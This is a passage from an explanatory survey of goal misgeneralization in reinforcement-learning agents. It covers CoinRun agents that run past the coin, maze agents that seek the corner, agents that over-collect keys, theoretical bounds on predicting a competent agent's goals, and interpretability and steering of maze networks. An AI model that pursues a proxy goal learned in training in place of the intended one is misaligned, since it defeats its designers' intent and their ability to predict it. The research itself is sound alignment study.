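In the medical example, $p$ is 0.4 and the right-hand side is 1.5. Since $a - b$ can't exceed 1, no set of outcomes could have excluded a treatment. The observer needs $p$ to be above one half to exclude any treatment. With the success rates in the table, 1 and 0.5, she could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had a $Z$ of 1. The more common the training situations are, the less the agent's unknown beliefs can affect the comparison, so if 90 percent of patients had a $Z$ of 1, a lead $a - b$ of just over 0.11 would be enough.

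In CoinRun, the coin was never in mid-level during training. As $p$ falls toward 0, the left-hand side of the first inequality falls to -1, its lowest possible value, and the observer can exclude nothing even though she knows that the agent wants the coin. Most people would still expect a skilled coin-seeker to stop for the coin, and they would probably be right, but only by also assuming that the agent expects a coin to work the same way wherever it lies. The theorem allows for every causal model that fits the record, including one in which mid-level coins are deadly, just as evidence that fits "green" and "grue" equally well cannot rule out "grue". Bellot and colleagues mention as a possible limitation that their bounds cover all compatible behaviors with certainty and attach no probabilities to them.

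Records from several environments narrow the range. Suppose the new situation fixes both the patients' blood pressure and their diet. If the agent is also grounded in an environment where someone fixed only the diet, the range is narrower than if both changes were new.

By contrast, if the agent learns only that blood pressure will work differently in the new hospital, but not how, the observer can never rule out a decision, whatever the record contains. She does a little better if she and the agent both know how common each kind of patient is there. In the paper's example, the agent moves to an older population in which 90 percent of patients have a $Z$ of 1. For those patients, the lowest possible advantages are -0.55 for treatment 1 and -1 for treatment 0. The method used to calculate these figures is conservative and may miss cases in which the agent is predictable.

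### Weaker and stronger assumptions

An agent's beliefs about its training environment may be slightly wrong, so Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1. A random search over such probabilities lowers the bounds in the medical example from -0.4 and -0.8 to -0.55 and -0.88. The search slightly misses the lowest possible bounds, which are -0.6 and -0.9, since an error of 0.1 can lower each relevant probability by 0.1 (unless it is already zero).

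An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. The paper accounts for this with a threshold $\lambda$: the observer rules out a decision only if another is better by more than $\lambda$. If 70 percent of the training patients had a $Z$ of 1, treatment 1 would be better by at least $0.70 - 0.65 = 0.05$. The observer could then rule out treatment 0 for a perfect maximizer, but not for an agent with a $\lambda$ of 0.1. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) likewise suggests that requiring exact maximization may be too strict, because it can be useful to treat an agent as having beliefs even if it doesn't maximize exactly.

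Both changes widen the range, whereas knowing more about causes narrows it. If the observer could assume that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, she could use the outcomes of patients who already had a $Z$ of 1 to predict the outcomes of patients whose $Z$ the drug sets to 1. The expected utilities would be 0.5 and 1, and she could exclude treatment 0. The paper proves a partial version of this, in which the assumption holds only among patients who are alike in some recorded respect. In the table the assumption is false, because a patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery, but predictions about the agent depend on whether the agent's model includes the assumption.

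### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The observer may want to know whether the agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful, as well as what it will do. Under one counterfactual definition of fairness, a decision is fair if the person would have done equally well as a member of the other group. Nobody ever observes the same person in both groups, so the observer can learn very little about this belief from the record. If members of one group average 0.7 after a decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed their average by anything from -0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes 0 and has a width of 1, so the observer can never show that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it believes its decisions are even close to fair.

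Harm is easier to bound. Bellot and colleagues define it as the probability, in the agent's model, that a patient does badly but would have done well under a baseline decision. Suppose an agent gives treatment 0 in training, where it works for 40% of patients, and the baseline is treatment 1, which works for 60%. The probability of harm in the agent's model must then be between 0.2 and 0.6. These bounds follow from the paper's definition. The formula printed in the paper is different and must contain an error, because it would assign the maximum harm to a choice between two treatments that always work.

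### Unknown beliefs and unknown goals

So far the observer has known the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent whose goal is a proxy for the recorded utility. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the observer can't use the record to rule out any preference the agent might have in the new situation. In the medical example, they assume that at least 90 percent of patients who do well by the recorded measure also do well by the agent's own measure. The bounds are then -0.64 and -0.82.

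These bounds come from multiplying a probability by 0.9 and subtracting 1, so they can never rise above zero. So this assumption alone can never exclude a treatment, however good the data, because it covers only the patients who do well. The agent might also count every failure of treatment 0 as a success. If the two measures also agreed 90 percent of the time about failures, a treatment could be excluded. With 90 percent of training patients at a $Z$ of 1 and the same success rates as before, treatment 1 would score at least 0.81 and treatment 0 at most about 0.6.

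Close agreement in training doesn't help predict whether the agent will pursue the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may adopt a goal that is correlated with the training objective in training but not elsewhere.

Whether the coin problem is about goals or beliefs depends partly on how one defines the utility. If the utility is touching the coin, an agent that heads for the wall has a different goal. If the utility is receiving reward, two agents can share that goal but disagree about whether the coin or the wall produces the reward. Both beliefs are grounded because reward has always come when the agent reached both. The two agents will act differently when the coin is moved away from the wall, just as two agents with different goals would.

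The distinction matters for agents that keep learning. An agent that wants reward and expects it at the wall should change course after reaching the wall a few times and getting nothing, while an agent that values the wall itself has no reason to. A CoinRun network with fixed weights and no memory cannot learn that the wall gives no reward, so both descriptions predict the same moves.

An observer who knows an agent's goal can, in principle, work out its beliefs from its behavior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that act almost optimally under every intervention on a single mechanism of their environment. If the observer knows the utility, such an agent's responses reveal an approximate causal model of everything relevant to that utility, and an exact one if the agent makes no errors. But the observer must watch the agent under all those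 interventions, including ones whose effects she may have hoped to predict. Amin and Singh do the reverse, using experiments to infer the reward of an optimal agent in an environment that the experimenter understands. If the observer knows neither the goal nor the beliefs, several combinations of the two can explain the same choice. For example, a system that gives treatment 0 to patients on the second drug could have model B and want them to recover, or have model A and want them to stay ill.

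### How realistic are optimality and grounding?

Bellot and colleagues' main claim is that, given competence and optimality, an AI system's behavior "partially determines" its actions in new environments. The theorems support this, and the two-thirds threshold shows that the claim has some content, but the numbers in the paper's medical example don't rule out any treatment. In a conference poster on the work, Bellot and colleagues name competence as the only assumption, but competence must then include a known utility, optimal choice and grounding.

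Many language models in early 2025 did not behave optimally. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models on building towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. It also tested each skill separately and calculated how well a model would do if it used those skills fully. Most models fell short of that level, often because they took too few measurements.

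More recently, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models for 16 judgments and decisions about each case, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. This supports treating capable models as roughly coherent decision-makers on yes-or-no questions, although their beliefs can be coherent and still be false.

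A smaller model did worse in a setting closer to the maze. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its moves. Its moves were often worse than the best available by those estimates, though less so after it had reasoned. The estimates are rough, since the fitted values predicted only 45 percent of new moves even after reasoning. In three clearer failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

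An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is competent may mistake its errors for sensible choices based on unusual beliefs. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent in the real environment, one can construct a false model of that environment in which the same policy looks competent.

Grounding is also a strong requirement. Bellot and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question, but such training rewards good choices rather than correct forecasts. A CoinRun agent can learn to jump when a saw is close without knowing how likely it is to die if it doesn't. A run also consists of hundreds of moves, each affecting what the agent sees next, and Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable where such feedback is important.

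A model can predict accurately in training and still be wrong about causes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets very well but, when tested on the forces behind those paths, gave answers that amounted to a nonsensical law of gravity. Ordinary training can therefore produce something like the strange causal models that widen the observer's range, so there is a practical reason to consider them as well as a mathematical one.

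## The CoinRun and maze experiments and what was found inside the networks

The theorems do not settle what a CoinRun agent will do when the coin is in the middle of a level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by moving the coin, and ran three more experiments with the same design. In each experiment, they put a trained agent in a kind of level it had not seen in training, where the intended goal and a plausible proxy require different actions.

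| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin next to the wall at the right end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| First maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Second maze | A yellow diagonal line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line, placed at random | Took the gem 89 percent of the time |
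| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

The behavior in each experiment was consistent across training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance events.

### What each test ruled out

In CoinRun, the agent kept dodging saws and monsters on its way to the end, so it was still skilled after the distribution shift. The result also counts against the hypothesis that the agent goes for any coin it sees. But the test levels still ended in a tall wall, so reaching the wall remained a possible goal. To distinguish "go to the wall" from "move right", Langosco and colleagues had to build a wall that the agent could run through.

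Another possible explanation is that the agent's goal is still the coin, but it recognizes a coin only beside a wall and runs right because coins have always been there. It would then pass a coin in mid-level and keep searching. Langosco and colleagues mention this kind of failure when they introduce the problem. The moved-coin test can't rule it out, since an agent searching for the coin and an agent that aims to go right would both end up at the far end. A level with a coin beside a wall on the agent's left might distinguish the two explanations, because the searching agent would have a reason to turn back.

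The first maze experiment gave a similar result. The agent ignored the cheese and found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the upper right corner. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so the upper right corner is also the farthest from the start. "Go to the upper right" and "get as far from the start as possible" would lead to different places only if someone moved the starting point as well.

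In both of these games, the agent could pursue either a position or an object, and it usually pursued the position. In the second maze, the yellow line could be anywhere during training, so the agent could not learn to seek a fixed position. In testing, it had to choose between a yellow gem, which had the right color, and a red line, which had the right shape. It took the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding mazes in which the only way to the gem led through the red line. With that many trials, the agent's true rate is probably between about 82 and 94 percent.

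Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward fit "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

The result also doesn't show that the agent seeks yellow, because it might be avoiding red or be drawn to gems for some other reason. The last possibility is less likely because, in an earlier version of the experiment, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Separating "yellow" from "not red" would require more colors. The maze game in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three colors and four shapes, which allows many more pairings.

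### Keys and chests

In the keys-and-chests game, the goals are less closely tied. The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while carrying a key, which uses up the key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests. The agent can open at most three chests, and it needs every key to do so. An agent that mainly collects keys will do well, since it will keep coming across chests on the way, but it won't do perfectly, because the reward comes from the chests.

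When given six keys and three chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only three keys and fetching the others took extra time. Langosco and colleagues summarize its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it may have learned this goal because keys provide more frequent feedback than opened chests.

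Over-collecting keys is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than running past a coin. If the agent's only mistake were to fetch surplus keys first, it would still open all the chests, but later. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step delay reduces the discounted value of a chest's reward by about 5 percent. An agent whose goal was to open chests, but which had never learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, would also collect surplus keys, because taking every key was always right in training.

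Another of the agent's behaviors is harder to explain that way. The game displays the keys in the inventory at the top right of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. This could still be a perceptual error, since the pictures look like keys, but it is the kind of error we would expect from an agent drawn to keys.

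*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies a separate agent trained on Heist, the Procgen game from which Langosco and colleagues made keys and chests. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The experimenter removed the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. As in keys and chests, the agent still pursued an object that it had needed during training but no longer needed.

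### What the CoinRun network responds to

These tests show where the agents go, but not what in the image makes them go there. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. They fed it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference at any stage.

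The critic's value estimate is clearly wrong, because reaching the end of a level without a coin gives no reward, but no training level could have corrected the error.

Langosco and colleagues also made *attribution maps*, which color each pixel according to how much the critic's estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They used only the size of the effect because its sign was often hard to understand. For example, saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. They conclude that the wall appears to affect the critic's estimate more than the coin does, though the coin may still have some effect.

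Both results concern the critic rather than the actor. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, which make up most of the network, but they can use the same information differently. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, while the actor ran through it. Someone predicting the agent's moves from the critic alone would have expected the agent to stop there.

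Inspecting a network only on ordinary levels can mislead, as an earlier study illustrates. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun network that failed about one level in 200. They looked for patterns that made particular parts of one layer respond most strongly, and gave the resulting features names such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" and "long left-facing wall". The critic used coins, among other things, to estimate the agent's chance of finishing the level.

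The published network has a coin detector and the coin counts in its favor, but the network did not seek out the coin when the CoinRun experimenters ran it on levels where the coin had been moved. Like their own agents, it went on to the end and ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. Hilton and colleagues had trained the network on the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version, but that seems a poor explanation for a failure that looks the same in both.

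The list of features contains a coin and a tall wall, the two candidates that the spectator could not separate by watching. Finding both inside the network does not show which of them the actor follows. The coin detector may also respond to things other than coins. Hilton and colleagues found that the critic's estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. If coins stand beside walls in every training level, a detector for "something yellowish beside a wall" works as well in those levels as a detector for coins, and a researcher who sees it respond only there will naturally call it a coin detector.

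Hilton and colleagues also tested one of their interpretations by editing the network. When they removed the effect of the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, and its other abilities hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature did what its label implied. But when they left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, the agent lost 32.20 percent of levels to them. The edit had produced only about two fifths of that increase, so the network had other ways of detecting saws, which the inspection had missed.

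### When a maze network goes for the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside the actor. They concentrated on one of 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a different network from the one in the first maze experiment. Each of the 15 had trained with the cheese on a random free square within a region at the top right. The region ranged from 1 by 1 square for the first network to 15 by 15 for the last, and was 5 by 5 for the one Mini and colleagues concentrated on.

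The choice of network affects what the study can show. The 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region, so "go to the corner" is a fair description of their goal. In the 5-by-5 network's training levels, the two goals were close but not exactly tied. An agent that went only to the corner square would often miss the cheese, so the network had some reason to look for it.

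Mini and colleagues tested this network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. To see which goal it pursued, they looked for *decision squares*, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. They excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In most of the rest it headed for the top right, though in some it reached neither goal.

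An agent might choose between the two at random, or its choice might depend on the maze. To find out, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. They used three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

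Always predicting that the agent gets the cheese is right 71.4 percent of the time. The regression was right in 82.4 percent of mazes not used to fit it, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The agent was less likely to get the cheese when each of the three distances was greater. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, and without it the accuracy fell to 75.9 percent.

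The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square is unexpected, because a mouse cannot walk through walls and an efficient cheese-seeker should respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues take the effect as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby prompts the mouse to pursue it. They are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps, and their caution is justified because the distances are strongly correlated with one another. When they repeated the analysis on the 13 networks trained with regions of 3 by 3 and larger, the mouse was less likely to go to the cheese in every network when the cheese was more steps away or farther from the corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

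Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". The statistics fit that description, but they also fit a network with a general drift toward the upper right and a response to cheese that weakens the farther the cheese is from where it was in training. The two descriptions give nearly the same predictions for the next run, and either is more useful for prediction than calling the agent a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker.

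### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer holds many grids of numbers, called *channels*, and the numbers are called *activations*. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a position in the image. About halfway through the maze network, one layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese.

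To test whether the 11 channels that track the cheese also affect the agent's moves, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, swaps with a different cheese position changed the most likely move at the decision square 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for swaps with the same position.

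The gap supports the reading, but if the hypothesis were strictly true, the 11 percent should have been close to zero. The channels apparently carry something besides the position of the cheese. The result was weaker when averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. The swaps shifted the probabilities of the agent's moves by 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 percent when it could be anywhere. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are smaller than one would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate.

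They then tried to steer the agent. In channel 55 they set a single activation to 5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for every square, they removed the cheese and calculated the *normalized path probability*, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to a target:

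$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps on the route, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. Taking the $t$-th root makes short and long routes comparable.

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave the agent an average probability of 0.647 per step of moving along the route to the target, across all target squares. Editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If every step of a ten-step route had these probabilities, the agent would make no wrong moves about 1.3 percent of the time with channel 55 edited and about 2.6 percent with all 11 edited. Its success rate could be higher, because it may still reach the target after a detour. Squares far from the route between the start and the corner were the hardest targets.

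Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. If the 11 channels were the network's only way of responding to cheese, editing them should have worked about as well. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

The researchers also edited the whole layer. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent played made it much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get higher up in the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The researchers could therefore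 suppress most of the agent's pursuit of the cheese, but not its pursuit of the corner, which was the unintended goal.

### Whether inspection breaks the tie

The symmetry argument concerns records of play on the training levels, and a network's weights are a different kind of evidence. Two networks that would respond differently to a displaced coin must have different weights, even if they made identical moves on a million training levels. Inspecting the weights can therefore, in principle, reveal a difference that watching the networks play those levels cannot, but the difference is hard to recognize.

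Tracking an object and pursuing it can look the same inside a network. An agent that fled from cheese would also need channels that track the cheese. Mini and colleagues could tell from the agent's behavior that their channels served pursuit, because it went toward the spot they edited. They also report that subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edit seems to have kept the agent from detecting the cheese at that spot, rather than making it indifferent to the cheese.

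Probes show the same problem more clearly. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained probes on another Procgen maze agent to detect whether one particular square contained cheese. The probes scored about 99 percent or better at many layers, including the first, which has barely processed the image. The first layer of a corner-seeking agent might well give the same score, because the cheese is in the image whether or not the agent pursues it. Oozeer and colleagues describe the results from probes and attribution as only correlational.

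It also matters which levels the researcher uses. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a student project on the same maze network, examined the last convolutional layer, close to where the network chooses its move. Many channels there clearly represent directions, such as "go up" or "go right". Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5-by-5 region, as in training, but often leads to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. A researcher who had looked only at training mazes would have found channels that reliably pointed to the cheese and might have concluded that the network was safe.

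Most of the informative results above come from inputs that never appeared in training, such as an end wall without a coin or a maze with the cheese in a new place. Inspecting the network this way requires levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, just as a behavioral test does. The advantage of inspection is that a researcher can feed the network still images or swap its activations without waiting for the agent to play, and can learn which feature is responsible for a choice as well as what the choice is.

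People can read some policies directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a small decision tree, a list of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. The agent learned a grid game in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree showed, before any test, that the policy would fail with other positions, and tests with the goal and the lava moved confirmed it. The case differs from CoinRun in two ways. The study presents it as goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck when the goal and the lava moved, which is closer to a capability failure. A tree that fits on a page is also much easier to read than a network with 3.5 million parameters.

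Later work on larger networks has made progress but has not settled the matter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) analyzed a network trained on procedurally generated mazes and again found a bias toward the top right corner. The cheese network had channels reserved for a particular target, but the Cape Town study of Heist found that the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer changed the agent's usual first target from the blue key to the green one, which it then took first 94 percent of the time. This effect would have been hard to predict from the network's structure, and according to the study, such an edit may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. The study also rests mostly on one saved copy of one small network.

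In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. They found channels that store the moves the agent is going to make. This stored plan is a good basis for predicting the agent's next moves in the current level, but it doesn't by itself show what the agent would plan for in a level where two goals conflict.

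The spectator's question assumes that an agent has one goal or the other, and the maze network casts doubt on that assumption. An agent that goes for the cheese when the cheese is near and for the corner when the cheese is far fits her training records as well as an agent that always seeks the cheese or always seeks the corner, so the symmetry argument applies to it too. A single probability that such an agent "seeks the cheese" is of little use. Mini and colleagues' regression predicts better because its prediction depends on where the cheese is. Even if the spectator had moved the cheese once and seen the mouse fetch it from three squares away, she would still not know what the mouse would do with cheese on the far side of the maze.

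## Repeated training runs and predicting the learned goal from training history

The spectator could get a prior for her own agent by training a hundred more with the same procedure, moving the coin for each, and counting how many stop for it. How informative this prior is depends on how closely agents trained by the same procedure resemble each other.

### Equal test scores, different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) introduced the sense of *underspecification* used here. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Those models may still behave differently on other data, and the procedure cannot select the ones its designers would prefer.

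One of the paper's examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Forecasters can estimate only this difference from the first weeks of data. A $\beta$ of 0.5 with a $D$ of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 10. But if both epidemics run their course, the standard equations predict that about 23 percent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 40 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the fitting program's arbitrary starting value of $D$ determined which pair it returned.

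They found the same thing in large networks when they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

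D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a *structural* failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. For example, a skin cancer classifier learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ignoring the marks would have lowered its training score, so one would expect every retrained copy to have the same defect. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that seeks the coin earns full reward in training, yet the agents ran past the coin on every reported seed. A strong inductive bias can evidently make the results of an underspecified procedure as uniform as those of a structural failure. Agreement between seeds therefore shows which goal the procedure tends to produce, but not that the training levels ruled out the other goal.

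### A thousand maze agents

In the second maze experiment, agents that had trained on a yellow line mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first ran the original code and found that the line was invisible in about half of the images the agent received, and the gem in about 20 percent. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent.

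An agent with no preference would have taken the gem in 65 percent of trials if it went to whichever object it could see and otherwise picked at random. The original figure of 89 percent is well above that, so visibility can't fully explain the result, but the result is weaker than it looked.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler game with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and pure-colored objects that never vanished. Training an agent took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million runs. Most conditions had 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set both the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on.

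Trained agents reached an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so a changed preference was easy to tell from lost skill. Agents heading for one object accidentally stepped on the other about 20 percent of the time, so choosing an object in 80 percent of runs counted as a full preference.

Of the first 100 agents, all trained on a yellow line, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, while several had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, without changing the training, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The agents seemed to care about color in the first test, but many seemed to care about shape in the second.

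This happens because an image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can detect a yellow line in either the red or the green grid, and training doesn't favor either one. If an agent relies on the green grid and the maze has a black background, a red line doesn't show up in that grid, so the agent goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line it trained on. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a red line but not a green one.

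This account predicts that the agents that choose a green line over a red one will also be the ones that choose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on 100 agents trained with black backgrounds, which were split roughly evenly between preferring the red line and preferring the green one. The first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). This supports the account well but leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned the shape.

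The choice of grid alone does not explain another result. The experimenters expected no misgeneralization from agents trained on a pure red line. But when they offered the 100 agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The experimenters say they cannot explain this result.

To look for rarer behavior, the researchers trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three grids, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Exactly one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They repeated each choice in 1,000 mazes, so chance in the testing is very unlikely to have produced this strong preference, even though some agent was bound to be the most extreme at something, given 11 choices and several ways of sorting the results. This agent really did differ from the others, and the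 difference came only from its random seed.

It was therefore misleading to say that the agents prefer color to shape. The agents often couldn't see the object with the right shape. The red line shared half of yellow's encoding, so the test set color against shape less cleanly than it appears to a human. The results also depended on which wrong color the experimenters chose, and partly on the backgrounds. The game's textures are unevenly spread over the three grids, and once the experimenters replaced them with black, the red and green tests gave much more similar results.

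### Training on one goal and then another

The color study varied the seed and mostly kept the training the same. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young instead varied what the agents trained on, used one seed for each training history, and asked whether the history predicts the agent's choices.

The agents trained in 8-by-8 mazes on a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. One agent trained on each of the 12 possible goals in a single stage. Copies of each agent then trained for a second stage, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a worthless second object, a *distractor*, in at least some of their mazes, bringing the total to 298.

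The tests used 24 objects, including green ones and two shapes that no agent had trained on. These make 276 pairs, and each agent faced each pair in 100 runs.

The agents had never had to choose between two such objects in training, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined the odds of choosing one object over the other. Under this model, an agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1 must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent.

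These preferences depended on the agent's whole training history. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. In recordings of the second stage alone, it would look the same as an agent trained only on red crosses, because both would fetch them competently. An observer who also knew about the first stage could predict that the two agents' preferences differ.

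Training on an earlier goal could also limit what the agent learned about a later one. When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent acquired a much weaker preference for the second goal's shape than it would have otherwise. Presumably the agent was already reaching the new goal because it was red, so training did little to teach it the goal's other features. Consistent with this, some agents' reward did not drop when their goal changed.

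### A formula for what training leaves behind

Brown and Young turned these observations into a prediction method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes in the tests, and simulates how training would change them. Each simulated stage moves the numbers in the direction that makes reaching the goal more likely, until the goal's value $v$ reaches a ceiling of $1/\tau$. An agent that has value $v$ for an object and nothing else to pursue reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the ceiling is about 1.43, and the probability at that ceiling is about 81 percent.

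Suppose the ten numbers start at zero. After training on a goal $g$, the value of another object is

$$v(\text{object}) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features the object has, and $\phi_g$ is the corresponding list for the goal. The diagonal entries of the table $S$ are weights for how readily the network picks up each feature, and the other entries record how training on one feature spills over to another. Without spillover, the second fraction is the sum of the squared weights of the features that the object shares with the goal, divided by the sum of the squared weights of all the goal's features. The weights are squared because a feature with twice the weight is learned twice as fast and counts twice as much.

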